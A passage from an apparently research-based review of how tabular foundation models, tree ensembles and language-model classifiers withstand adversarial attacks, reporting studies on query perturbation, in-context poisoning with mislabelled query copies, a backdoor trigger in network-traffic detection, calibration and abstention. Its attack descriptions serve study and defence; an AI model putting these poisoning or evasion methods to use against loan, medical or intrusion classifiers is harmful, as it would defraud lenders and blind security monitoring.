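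Suppose that these two rules are the only candidates, that they are equally common among the invented tables, and that whichever is true holds for 90% of borrowers. The income rule fits all ten borrowers and the debt rule nine, so the data favour the income rule by 9 to 1. After the change, the probability of repayment is

$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18.$$

The model predicts default with 82% confidence, where the income rule alone would give 90%. If each rule held for only 80% of borrowers, the odds would be 4 to 1 and the confidence would be 68%. A lender who reviews every prediction below 80% confidence would catch the second error but not the first. The prediction still flips in both cases, and the drop in confidence depends on how noisy the invented tables were.

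There are also reasons to expect little protection. The invented tables contain no rows altered by an attacker, so the network learns which label an ordinary row with these values would have, and an altered row may not be ordinary. Attention weights change gradually with the query, so the output need not jump as it does in a tree, but it can still change very steeply. An attacker can also use the output's gradient to find changes that lead to a wrong answer.

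### Attacks on the query

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* attacked version 2 of TabPFN and the first TabICL on three data sets with known relations among the features: loan requests (28 features, 9 relations), phishing web addresses (63 features, 14 relations) and intensive-care patients (186 features, 31 relations). Each model received up to 10,000 labelled rows. The attacker knew these rows and the network's weights but did not change the rows. The attack first used the gradient to change the record being classified, repairing it to obey the relations, and then ran Simonetto and colleagues' search. The table gives the share of cases in the class of interest that each model classified correctly before and after the attack.

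| Model | Loans | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 59.7% / 9.0% | 97.1% / 25.2% | 70.7% / 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6% / 10.2% | 96.7% / 20.2% | 75.5% / 30.5% |
| Random forest | 64.6% / 27.5% | 95.9% / 48.3% | 49.3% / 11.0% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% / 10.3% | 97.4% / 16.3% | 80.4% / 35.7% |
| STG (a neural network trained on each data set) | 66.0% / 52.6% | 93.3% / 56.9% | 77.6% / 63.6% |

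The foundation models have no clear advantage over tree ensembles. The forest was more robust on two of the three data sets, and XGBoost did about as well as TabPFN overall. STG, which does not compare the query with labelled examples at prediction time, was the most robust on all three.

Tree ensembles have no gradient for an attack to follow, so the study tested them only with the search, and a stronger attack might lower their results. The foundation models' results could also fall, since extending the search from 50 to 200 rounds more than halved them on phishing. The study counts wrong answers but doesn't report how confident the models were in them.

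Records altered to fool one model often fooled another. Loan requests altered to fool XGBoost lowered TabPFN's accuracy from 59.6% to 28.8%, and those altered to fool TabPFN lowered XGBoost's from 67.9% to 32.7%. Keeping the labelled rows secret offers some protection. TabPFN's accuracy on loan requests was 46.0% when the attacker had only a tenth of its labelled rows, and 9.2% when the attacker had all of them.

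In a second comparison, *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), Nassiri, Challa and colleagues used random changes as a control. They trained a small neural network to imitate each model's output, altered rows to fool the imitation, and tested those rows on the real model. They used two collections of network traffic, CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT, and let every feature change. On CIC-IDS2017, the chosen changes flipped up to 38 percentage points more predictions than random changes of the same size, for both TabPFN-2.5 and XGBoost. TabICL's largest gap was 35 points. When changes could be as large as 0.5 standard deviations, the largest size tested, random changes flipped almost as many of TabICL's predictions as the attack did, so it was sensitive to changes in general.

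*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* had found that XGBoost resisted attack on the same traffic collection when the attacker could change only 42 of 82 features. The new result is consistent with the suggestion that the features the attacker couldn't change protected the model. But Nassiri and colleagues also trained on only 2,000 rows, measured changes on a different scale and removed seven of the most informative features. Any of these differences could have made the model easier to fool.

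### Altering the examples as a defence

Because a foundation model's prediction depends on the labelled rows, a defender can change those rows instead of retraining the network. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* splits the rows into five parts, attacks each part while the other four serve as the labelled examples, and replaces the attacked rows with their altered copies, keeping the correct labels. It repeats this for up to 20 rounds, always starting from the original values so that no row changes by more than the allowed amount.

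| Correct after attack | Loans | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, no defence | 9.0% | 25.2% | 30.8% |
| TabPFN, weights retrained on attacks | 12.0% | 31.2% | 31.1% |
| TabPFN, labelled rows altered | 41.2% | 69.4% | 51.5% |
| TabICL, no defence | 10.2% | 20.2% | 30.5% |
| TabICL, weights retrained on attacks | 20.4% | 22.6% | 32.2% |
| TabICL, labelled rows altered | 39.6% | 75.6% | 54.7% |

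Altering the rows worked much better than retraining and only slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs. Its success depended on which attack the defender used to alter them. When the defender used only the slope-following part, TabPFN resisted that part on 94.7% of phishing cases but the full attack on only 25.9%, hardly more than without a defence. Some conventional networks trained on attacks did even better than TabPFN with altered rows, and one kept 69.9% on loans. The study did not test any robustly trained tree ensembles.

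Labelled examples can make a model more robust if they include altered inputs. Ordinary examples alone did not improve robustness.

### Corrupted examples

An attacker can also leave the query alone and corrupt the labelled rows. Biloš and colleagues did this in several ways on 49 data sets and retrained XGBoost on the same corrupted rows:

| Corruption | TabPFN accuracy | XGBoost accuracy |
|---|---|---|
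| None | 0.854 | 0.828 |
| Noisy extra rows | 0.845 | 0.821 |
| Wrong labels on the rows closest to all the others | 0.828 | 0.782 |
| Wrong labels near the class boundary | 0.843 | 0.819 |
| Values replaced by their rank in the column | 0.756 | 0.737 |

TabPFN stays ahead throughout, although its lead under rank replacement could be due to chance. Most of its lead existed before the examples were corrupted. TabPFN lost less accuracy than XGBoost when the most central rows had wrong labels (2.6 points against 4.6), but slightly more under the other three corruptions in the table. These results measure the average accuracy lost when examples are damaged, not how TabPFN responds when someone chooses a small change to one query.

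Corruption aimed at a single prediction is far more effective. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) gave the models up to 2,400 labelled rows and replaced one with an exact copy of the query carrying the wrong label. This reversed 53% of TabICL's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN-3.5's, averaged over 30 data sets. Three such copies reversed 94% and 97%. Copies with the correct label reversed almost none, and performance on other queries hardly changed, so routine accuracy checks would miss the attack.

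TabPFN-3.5 makes its prediction by an explicit vote over the labelled rows, so its vote weights show where its confidence comes from. For the predictions that flipped, the average weights were:

| Wrongly labelled copies | Weight on the copies | Weight on other rows of the wrong class | Weight on rows of the right class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 45% | 23% |
| 3 | 72% | 24% | 4% |

In the predictions that one copy flips, rows of the wrong class had only 11% of the weight before the attack. The copy usually gets the largest weight of any row, but less than half of the total. It also increases the weight of genuine rows from the wrong class, and together they flip the prediction. With three copies, the model is on average 96% confident in the wrong answer.

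Trained models are vulnerable too. One wrongly labelled copy of the query in the training data reversed 98.7% of a random forest's correct predictions, 52% of those of CatBoost, a gradient-boosting program, and 1.8% of a logistic regression's. The forest's rate is probably so high because about two thirds of its trees train on a sample that includes the copy, and a tree grown until its leaves are pure gives the identical query the copy's label.

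A corrupted row affects a forest only when someone retrains it, but if a foundation model takes its labelled rows from a live database, a new row affects the next prediction, and the attacker can delete it afterwards. Someone who records loan outcomes could add a copy of their own application marked "repaid" just before applying. Alparslan recommends restricting who can write to the database, logging the rows behind each prediction and checking for duplicates of the query. In the experiments, the duplicate check found every copy and flagged 2% of ordinary queries, but it would miss a near copy.

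Nassiri and colleagues planted a more general weakness, called a backdoor. In ten of 2,000 labelled rows, they set a few features to 10 standard deviations above the mean and marked the rows as harmless traffic. On the CIC-IDS2017 dataset, TabPFN-2.5 then classified 95.9% of attack traffic with the same extreme values as harmless, and TabICL classified 99.7% as harmless. The extreme values did not make either model less certain, apparently because labelled rows with the same values were marked harmless. XGBoost was unaffected, but only because the researchers trained it on clean rows.

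Attackers who could only choose among genuine, correctly labelled rows achieved much less. Filling a fifth of the table with rows close to the opposite class caused no systematic loss of accuracy. The researchers tried only this way of choosing rows, on data that was easy for all three models to classify.

### Robust to noise, and robust to difficult tables

Robustness to noisy features and robustness to wrong labels are easy to confuse with resistance to altered queries. Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, tested TabPFN on synthetic tables with two informative features and up to 510 random ones. Its ranking accuracy stayed high and stable, and its attention stayed on the informative pair. It also coped with up to 128 distorted versions of those two features, and they report strong results with up to 35% of the labels wrong.

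This is useful when a table has many irrelevant columns. But an attacker would change the informative features, and concentrating attention on two columns doesn't prevent that. Random label errors are also much less harmful than Alparslan's single wrong label, which is exactly where the model gets its evidence.

Peroni and colleagues use adversarial pretraining, in which an adversary chooses the kinds of invented table that the network trains on. Simply choosing the hardest tables would favour ones that no model can learn. Instead, the adversary looks for settings $\theta$ of the table generator where the network lags furthest behind the best of several conventional models $f_i$, such as XGBoost and random forests:

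$$\min_W \max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim p(\theta)}\left[L(g_W; \phi) - \min_i L(f_i; \phi)\right],$$

where $L$ is the prediction error on tables from generator $\phi$. In practice, they spread the training over many difficult settings to avoid fitting just one. With 90,000 extra tables, about 1% of the original number, TabPFN's average normalised score rose from 0.75 to 0.82 on one benchmark and from 0.90 to 0.93 on another.

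The adversary never alters a query, so these gains are in accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of table. Robust training for trees uses the same max-min form, but its adversary alters individual rows within a set limit. Adversarial pretraining would address small changes directly if its adversary altered the queries in the invented tables in the same way.

### Do these models know when to abstain?

On ordinary inputs, these models' probabilities are mostly trustworthy. The usual measure is expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. *TabTune* (2025) reports an error of 0.022 for TabICL on one large benchmark and 0.028 to 0.043 for version 2 of TabPFN across several, or about two to four percentage points. But Mitra, another tabular foundation model, had an error above 0.19, and further training made TabICL's calibration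 much worse on one benchmark.

Good calibration also carries over to some data that was not originally tabular. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) tested models on rows of numerical summaries that other networks had produced from such data. TabICL's second version had a calibration error of 0.019, compared with 0.037 for the best conventional method.

Johnson and colleagues tested whether TabPFN-2.5 gives uncertain predictions when it has little data. They had it predict numbers with 95% intervals and compared it with Gaussian processes, a classical method that also averages over possible explanations of the data. On a wavy test function with ten inputs and 100 labelled rows, TabPFN's typical error was about half the standard deviation of the target, and its intervals were correspondingly wide. The Gaussian process was far more accurate, with narrow intervals. On an engineering problem with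 40 rows, the Gaussian process gave very narrow intervals that often missed the true value by a lot, while TabPFN's were about 15 times as wide and rarely missed it. A system could use such wide intervals to decide when to abstain, at least on ordinary inputs.

Other work extracts more detailed signals from TabPFN. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) turns the model's output into a set of plausible probabilities, which is wide when the model lacks data. A system could abstain if the set included both a high and a low probability of repayment. *Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN* (2026) uses the model's internal representations to study when its predictions can be trusted, but it assesses a whole set of labelled rows at a time, so it can't single out one altered query.

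None of these results shows that TabPFN or TabICL would abstain after a small, deliberately chosen change to the input. The calibration results concern ordinary inputs, and the attack studies count reversed predictions without letting the models abstain. A proper test would set a confidence cutoff on ordinary rows, then search for small changes to the query that produce a wrong prediction with confidence above that cutoff.

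The transfer results do allow a rough estimate for a simpler rule, which abstains when XGBoost and TabPFN disagree. On phishing addresses altered to fool XGBoost, XGBoost was right 16.3% of the time and TabPFN 62.5%, so they disagreed on at least 46% of them. On unaltered phishing addresses, each was right about 97% of the time, so they disagreed on at most about 6%. The rule would have given a wrong answer on at most 38% of the altered addresses, compared with 84% for XGBoost alone.

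On loans, the same rule would still have been wrong on at least 61% of the altered requests, because the changes usually fooled both models. An attacker who knew the rule would also look for changes that fool both models at once, which the study didn't try.

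## Language models that read feature names and reason about an input

Unlike a tree ensemble or TabPFN, a language model can use the meaning of feature names. It has learned from ordinary text, for example, that someone with a yearly income of 48,000 dollars earns about 4,000 a month. In principle, it could spot a record that makes no sense, explain the problem and decline to predict.

### How a row becomes text

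A program first has to write the row out as text. The simplest template lists each feature's name with its value, such as "income: 50.4, debt: 18". Sanatizadeh, Fatemi and colleagues report in *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) that early systems using such templates could compete with gradient-boosted trees when there were 16 to 64 labelled examples. The language-model systems usually did worse on large tables and on tasks that depend heavily on continuous numbers.

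Other templates read more like a description. Li (2026), in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, gives the model a list of possible labels, then briefly describes a network connection by its protocol, its duration of 30 seconds, and the 1,024 bytes sent and 512 received.

The model splits this text into tokens, short strings of characters that it processes one by one. Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025) point out in *Robustness is Important* that OpenAI's GPT-4o needs four tokens to write 0.1875: "0", ".", "187" and "5". So a number doesn't reach the model as a single quantity. The model has no fixed threshold for an input to cross, but it isn't guaranteed to make similar predictions for neighbouring numbers. For example, every digit changes between 50.0 and 49.9, so the model needs to have learned that the two are close.

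Developers can use a language model to turn the text into a prediction in two ways. They can fine-tune a text classifier, which means taking a network already trained on ordinary text and training it further on labelled rows, so that it outputs only a score for each class. Or they can ask a model to reason in words before it answers. Only the second approach fits the proposal of a model that reasons about its input. A text classifier may learn relations among features, but its training, like a tree ensemble's, does not reward detecting contradictions.

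Many experiments fall in between. They use a model that could reason in words but make it answer with a bare label.

### Attack traffic that drifts towards the average

Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, compared how well XGBoost and RoBERTa, a fine-tuned text classifier, detect network attacks. XGBoost received 29 features as numbers, and RoBERTa received the same features as a string of names and values. They tested both models on new traffic from the training network, traffic from another network, and altered attacks.

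Their main score is F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of alarms that are real) and recall $R$ (the share of attacks detected):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

XGBoost and RoBERTa scored about the same on unaltered traffic from the same network. XGBoost scored 0.997 on UNSW-NB15 and 0.978 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, while RoBERTa scored 0.994 and 0.975.

For the altered attacks, Atif and Ali moved each attack flow in UNSW-NB15 part of the way towards the average harmless flow, $\mu$:

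$$x' = (1 - s)\,x + s\,\mu.$$

At $s = 0.2$, the attack moves every feature it may change 20% of the way to that feature's harmless average. It changes 23 of the 29 features together and leaves the other six fixed because they are categories, such as the protocol. It also keeps values non-negative, rounds packet and byte counts to whole numbers, and never lets the retransmitted bytes exceed the total. The test set combined 15,000 altered attack flows with 15,000 unaltered harmless flows.

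| Distance moved towards the harmless average | XGBoost, F1 | RoBERTa, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| 5% | 0.972 | 0.970 |
| 10% | 0.970 | 0.980 |
| 15% | 0.692 | 0.955 |
| 20% | 0.619 | 0.968 |
| 30% | 0.741 | 0.955 |
| 40% | 0.820 | 0.888 |
| 50% | 0.772 | 0.945 |
| 70% | 0.655 | 0.925 |

The models perform similarly with changes of up to 10%. At 20%, XGBoost detects only 45% of the altered attacks, while RoBERTa detects about 94%. RoBERTa flags only 0.8% of harmless flows, compared with 0.6% for XGBoost, so indiscriminate flagging doesn't explain its higher detection rate.

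XGBoost's score then recovers, although the attacks keep moving towards harmless traffic. Atif and Ali suggest, but didn't test, that flows first cross thresholds on a few important features and later cross others that push the prediction back. Anyone with the model could easily test this by listing the thresholds that flows cross between 10% and 15% and checking which trees change their output. RoBERTa's score also falls and recovers, around 40%, though it has no thresholds on single features.

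Atif and Ali also hypothesize that the text gives RoBERTa extra structure, including the feature names. But every row contains the same names in the same places, so the names can't distinguish one flow from another. They can only help through what RoBERTa learned about such words before fine-tuning. Replacing them with meaningless labels and retraining would show whether they matter.

RoBERTa's stability may also have a less flattering explanation: it may associate averaged values themselves with attacks, since an average of many flows can look unlike any real flow. The result at 100% suggests this. There, all the altered attacks become the same row, with the harmless average in every feature that is allowed to change. XGBoost classifies that row as harmless, while RoBERTa classifies it as an attack. Atif and Ali rightly exclude this case from their comparison because it amounts to a single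 decision. They acknowledge that an attacker who moved each flow towards a similar harmless flow might be harder to detect.

RoBERTa's result also comes from a single training run, while XGBoost's comes from four. The developers chose the best version of RoBERTa partly by its performance on 4,000 flows that they later used for testing, which may have slightly inflated its score. Neither model could abstain, so the experiment can't show whether RoBERTa would have abstained on the attacks it missed.

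### The same models on another network

When Atif and Ali trained the models on UNSW-NB15 and tested them on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the ranking reversed. Both models detected 87% of attacks, but XGBoost flagged 27% of harmless flows and RoBERTa flagged 78%. XGBoost's F1 score was 0.812 and RoBERTa's was 0.658. When the training and test datasets were swapped, both models missed more than 96% of attacks.

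XGBoost's lead depends on which features the models could use. XGBoost scored an F1 of 0.997 on the network it was trained on with either 36 or 32 features, but on the second network it scored only 0.049 with 36 and 0.028 with 32. Some of the features identified the machines in the recording rather than the attacks. One was the time-to-live counter, which reveals the sender's operating system and distance. Atif and Ali chose a set of 29 features because XGBoost did well on the second network with it. They did not choose features for RoBERTa in this way, so the comparison favours XGBoost.

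A text classifier that resists one kind of alteration can still raise false alarms on unfamiliar harmless traffic. It might avoid many of them by abstaining on unfamiliar flows, but that would require a useful measure of its own uncertainty.

### Why XGBoost held firm elsewhere

XGBoost's collapse at 15% seems to conflict with the intrusion-detection study on CIC-IDS2017, where an exact search certified nearly all detections. Several design differences could explain this.

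The CIC-IDS2017 attacker could not change 40 of the 82 features. Atif and Ali hold only six categories fixed, so their attack can change almost all of XGBoost's inputs. They had also removed packet lengths, TCP flags and window sizes from the data because they suspected that these features identified the recording equipment. An ensemble that had these features might have relied on them and been harder to fool.

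The changes also differ in size. Suppose an attack flow carries 100 bytes and the average harmless flow 10,000. Moving 20% of the way gives

$$0.8 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 10{,}000 = 2{,}080 \text{ bytes},$$

about 21 times the original. The largest budget in the CIC-IDS2017 tests let the attacker multiply a typical feature by about five. Atif and Ali's attack may therefore soon go beyond the changes that the certificates cover.

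So the two results don't contradict each other. The data sets differ too, and no experiment has varied these factors one at a time on the same model. One could run the exact search on Atif and Ali's XGBoost model, first with all 23 features free to change and then with only those an attacker controls. This would separate the effect of the features from the effect of the distance.

### A ranking that depends on the data

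Li tested seven language models with 3.8 to 32 billion parameters on five data sets of network traffic, alongside LightGBM, another gradient-boosting program. Some of the language models were fine-tuned on network traffic, and others used only their general training. Li kept the 27 combinations of model and data set that were reasonably accurate on unaltered traffic.

The attacker could change only features that the sending machine controls directly. Li chose the changes to cause errors in a separate XGBoost model, then tested every model on the same altered rows. The table shows the share of correct answers that became wrong, averaged over limits on the size of the change from 1% to 50% of each feature's range.

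| Data set | Features the attacker could change | Language models | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 20 of 41 | 28.6% | 32.0% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 15 of 41 | 29.3% | 32.7% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 14 of 25 | 69.1% | 47.8% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 27 of 83 | 54.0% | 7.5% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 25 of 82 | 30.8% | 44.1% |

The language models were 7.2 times as vulnerable as LightGBM on RT-IoT2022, but the order reversed on HIKARI-2021, where LightGBM was 1.43 times as vulnerable as the language models. Errors here include mistaking one type of attack for another and flagging harmless traffic. A conventional neural network appeared far more robust than either, but Li attributes this to the adversarial attack, which was built on a tree ensemble and transferred poorly to the neural network.

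The language models' errors depended little on the size of the change. On RT-IoT2022, a budget of 1% reversed 47% of their correct answers, and a budget of 50% reversed 58%. To test how much the choice of changes mattered, Li also gave one of the models, LLaMA3-8B, rows altered at random. Random changes reversed 45% of its correct answers on RT-IoT2022, and deliberate changes reversed 61%. When the row was in a different text format, random changes were at least as effective as deliberate ones. Much of this fragility is therefore a general sensitivity to altered text, which faulty sensors or typing errors might also trigger.

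The attack could produce fractions of a packet, and these appeared in the prompt. On NSL-KDD, rounding such values to whole numbers made the attack 22% to 26% less successful at budgets of 15% or more. A person who read that a connection had sent 3.4 packets would suspect an error in the record. The language models had no chance to report one, because Li limited each answer to 16 tokens and counted anything other than a label as wrong. The results therefore show only how the labels changed, and leave open what the models would have written with room to reason or abstain.

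Defences that suit trees didn't carry over to language models either. With an attack budget of 5%, rounding the controllable features to steps of 5% of their range cut the attack's success against LightGBM by 60% on RT-IoT2022 and 57% on HIKARI-2021. Against one language model on each data set, rounding cut success by 7% on RT-IoT2022 and raised it by 14% on HIKARI-2021. Retraining LightGBM with a quarter of altered rows removed at least 97% of the successful attacks without lowering its F1 on ordinary traffic. Li tested only changes that fooled a separate model, so an attack designed for the retrained model might do better.

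### Renaming a column

If a language model predicts from the meaning of the features, then changes that leave the meaning alone should leave its predictions alone. Liu and colleagues tested this on invented data, so that no model could have seen it before. Each target was a weighted sum of ten numbers plus a little noise:

$$Y = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \beta_i X_i + \text{noise}.$$

They gave GPT-4o-mini 10, 20 or 500 solved examples in the prompt, or fine-tuned it on 4,000. Then they changed only the presentation. They renamed the variables from "X0", "X1" and so on to "First_Variable", "Second_Variable" and so on, shuffled the columns, reversed the examples, switched to another text format or dropped digits far beyond the decimal point. The table gives the change in average error for one version of the data:

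| Change | 10 examples | 20 examples | 500 examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New variable names | 82% | 40% | 6% | 2% |
| New column order | 1% | 9% | 11% | 3% |

Reversing the order of the ten examples raised the average error by 69%. When Liu and colleagues added a sentence telling the model that the order did not matter, the error still rose by 44%. With 500 examples, the same sentence made the model more sensitive to their order.

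Reordering a random forest's rows or columns, or dropping digits, changed its error by 0.15% or less, no more than retraining it with another random seed did. A random forest does not take feature names as input. TabPFN's error changed by 0.2% to 3%, depending on the change and the number of examples.

Someone who falsifies a loan application can't rename the lender's columns, so this isn't an attack in the usual sense. But it does show that names have effects unrelated to their meaning, because switching between "X0" and "First_Variable" changed the predictions even though the two names are equally uninformative. Liu and colleagues tested two language models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B, which are both old by now. Llama-3-8B was less sensitive, with changes of up to 10%. Newer models may be less sensitive still, but a lender would have to check this for its own prompt, whereas it can assume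 that a forest's predictions don't depend on column names.

### Models that write out their reasoning

Sanatizadeh and colleagues tested a system closer to the full proposal. GPT-4o first interprets the features and suggests useful combinations of them. The system then retrieves five or ten similar labelled rows, and GPT-4o reasons step by step and gives a probability.

They compared it with automated tools that train and combine many conventional models, including boosted trees. The language-model system did about as well as these tools or better on five widely circulated data sets, but fell behind on six that they describe as newer than GPT-4o's training data. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for H2O, one of the automated tools, and for the language-model system with ten retrieved rows.

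| Data set | H2O | GPT-4o system |
|---|---|---|
| Student depression | 0.910 | 0.842 |
| Postpartum depression | 0.998 | 0.809 |
| Employee satisfaction | 0.940 | 0.912 |
| Effect of AI tools on grades | 0.508 | 0.500 |
| Rental prices | 0.997 | 0.982 |
| Intensive-care admission | 0.903 | 0.731 |

The system also tended to predict intensive care. It correctly identified every patient who went to intensive care but only 28% of those who didn't, compared with 78% for H2O.

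Sanatizadeh and colleagues conclude that the earlier success probably came from memory, since language models can recite some classic tables. Their reference list dates the two depression data sets to 2023, before GPT-4o's training ended, so these may not have been new to the model. But the system did poorly on both, so if GPT-4o had seen them, it gained little from that.

Useful abstention depends on the system's confidence dropping on hard cases. Two of the automated tools showed this pattern strongly on the depression and satisfaction data, with a correlation of about −0.85 between difficulty and confidence. For the language-model systems, the correlation was sometimes as weak as −0.17, and one older system was more confident on harder cases in the AI-tools data. Retrieving similar rows partly closed the gap, but helped least on unusual cases.

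Longer reasoning doesn't guarantee better predictions. *TabXLLM* (2025) reports results for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, on table rows without labelled examples. It was right on 79% of the Adult census data, compared with 67% for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model. On arrhythmia data, DeepSeek-R1 was right on 61% and Qwen-2.5-7B on 67%.

These comparisons measure accuracy on ordinary rows, so they don't show how a model that reasons in words responds when someone slightly changes a row to mislead it. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later models may reason about tables much better.

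### Stated confidence that hardly moves

A language model that answers in words can also state its confidence. Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, asked Qwen 2.5 7B to predict acute kidney injury from the hospital records of 300 patients, and to give a confidence between 0 and 1. They varied what the prompt contained:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
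|---|---|---|
| Patient's record only | 49.0% | 0.86 |
| Record and the five features that most influenced XGBoost | 52.0% | 0.86 |
| Record and four labelled patients | 68.3% | 0.94 |
| All of these | 75.3% | 0.94 |

With the record alone, the model did no better than guessing and identified none of the patients with kidney injury, yet its stated confidence was 0.86. Its confidence depended on whether the prompt contained labelled patients, and was nearly the same for right and wrong answers. If a review is a tenth as bad as an error, Chow's rule refers patients for review when confidence is below 0.9. The model would then refer almost every patient under the first two prompts and almost none under the other two.

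Dasula and colleagues did find a way to estimate when the language model was right, but it relied on XGBoost. They listed each model's five most important features for a patient. A small separate model used the overlap between the two lists, along with both models' confidence, to predict whether the language model's answer was correct. With four labelled patients in the prompt, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 25 percentage points to 8. The new estimate ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 71% of the time, compared with 53% for the language model's stated confidence.

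This evidence comes from one small model that had to answer in a fixed format without reasoning first. It rules out treating stated confidence as reliable by default, but it doesn't show that every language model's stated confidence is uninformative.

### Room to say "uncertain"

A prompt can offer "uncertain" as an answer instead of asking for a number. Ji and Kim (2025) did this in *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, where they showed each model the address, a screenshot and the code of 19,131 phishing sites and 243 harmless ones.

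| Model | Phishing sites: detected / missed / uncertain | Harmless sites: passed / flagged / uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.9% / 0.9% / 5.2% | 74.9% / 2.9% / 22.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.5% / 2.8% / 6.7% | 89.3% / 6.2% / 4.5% |
| Qwen | 65.2% / 5.2% / 29.6% | 67.9% / 1.2% / 30.9% |
| Llama | 70.1% / 28.7% / 0.2% | 93.4% / 6.6% / 0.0% |

Of the sites that GPT-4.1 classified, it was right on 99% of the phishing ones and 96% of the harmless ones, but it gave no answer on more than a fifth of harmless sites. Llama hardly ever abstained, though it missed more than a quarter of the phishing sites. It refused to respond to 1% of the phishing sites.

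When GPT-4.1 was uncertain, the reason it gave was usually missing information, often because the researchers had shortened the page's code. That is a sensible reason to abstain, but it differs from noticing a deliberate change, since an altered table row is normally complete.

In *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) offered language models "I don't know" as an answer on deliberately altered inputs. The models had to choose a name for a piece of program code. The attack inserted print statements and code that never runs, or renamed variables, to mislead a much smaller model without changing what the program did.

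| Model | "I don't know" on unaltered code | "I don't know" on altered code | Wrong on altered code, without / with the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 27.8% | 83.2% | 29.5% / 6.4% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 21.0% / 22.1% |
| Claude 2 | 2.3% | 8.1% | 23.0% / 19.1% |

GPT-3.5 abstained far more often on altered code, but this removed more correct answers than wrong ones. With the option to abstain, it named about 10% of the altered pieces correctly, down from about 70% without it, while its wrong answers fell by 23 percentage points. GPT-4, the stronger model, never abstained. Zhang and colleagues had also asked for a stated confidence, but dropped this because the model sometimes changed its answer between runs while its confidence stayed high.

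The option to answer "unknown" also didn't help much in a later test. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gave three newer language models that option when judging altered malicious files, and they used it in only 3 of 105 verdicts.

Telling the model to undo the changes before answering worked much better on the altered code. GPT-4 wrote the instructions itself after seeing examples and a description of the attack, and they cut its errors on altered code from 21.0% to 3.9%. It still answered 95% of the unaltered pieces it had got right before.

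This is perhaps the best evidence that a language model can use context against an attack, but it depends on the alteration being visible in the input. Code that never runs is visibly pointless, whereas if someone lowers the loan applicant's income from 50.4 to 49.4, the record looks exactly like the genuine record of someone who earns 49.4. If the record also gave a monthly income of 4.2 thousand, a model could notice the mismatch, but a one-line program could also check for it.

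### Handing cases from trees to a language model

A faster design uses the trees for most inputs and passes only doubtful ones to a language model. Atif and Ali's XGBoost model classified about 5,800 times as many flows per second as RoBERTa, and a model that writes out its reasoning would probably be even slower than RoBERTa.

The design helps only if the language model does better on the cases it receives. Dasula and colleagues grouped their 300 patients by XGBoost's confidence and compared it with the language model, which had four labelled patients in its prompt:

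| XGBoost's confidence | Patients | XGBoost right | Language model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 35 | 74.3% | 54.3% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 160 | 73.1% | 73.8% |
| above 0.85 | 105 | 99.0% | 64.8% |

Handing the 35 least certain cases to the language model would have reduced the number of correct predictions among them from 26 to 19. In the middle group, the language model got one more patient right than XGBoost, which is no real difference. Dasula and colleagues confirm that using a simple confidence cutoff to decide which cases to hand over did no better than XGBoost alone.

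They see more promise in the two models failing on different patients. The language model was right and XGBoost wrong for nine of the 300. A perfect rule for choosing between the models would have raised accuracy from XGBoost's 82.3% to 85.3%, but it would have to choose the language model for those nine patients without also choosing it for the 51 for whom only XGBoost was right. A stronger language model could change these numbers, since this one had 7 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering.

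Sanatizadeh and colleagues also combined the two kinds of model. XGBoost consistently made better final predictions than their language-model system, but the language model was somewhat useful earlier for identifying relevant features and combinations of them.

The confidence cutoff can keep altered inputs from reaching the language model. If the lender sends it only applications that the trees classify with less than 80% confidence, the lender won't send the one from the applicant whose income has dropped to 49.4, because the trees predict default with 94% confidence.
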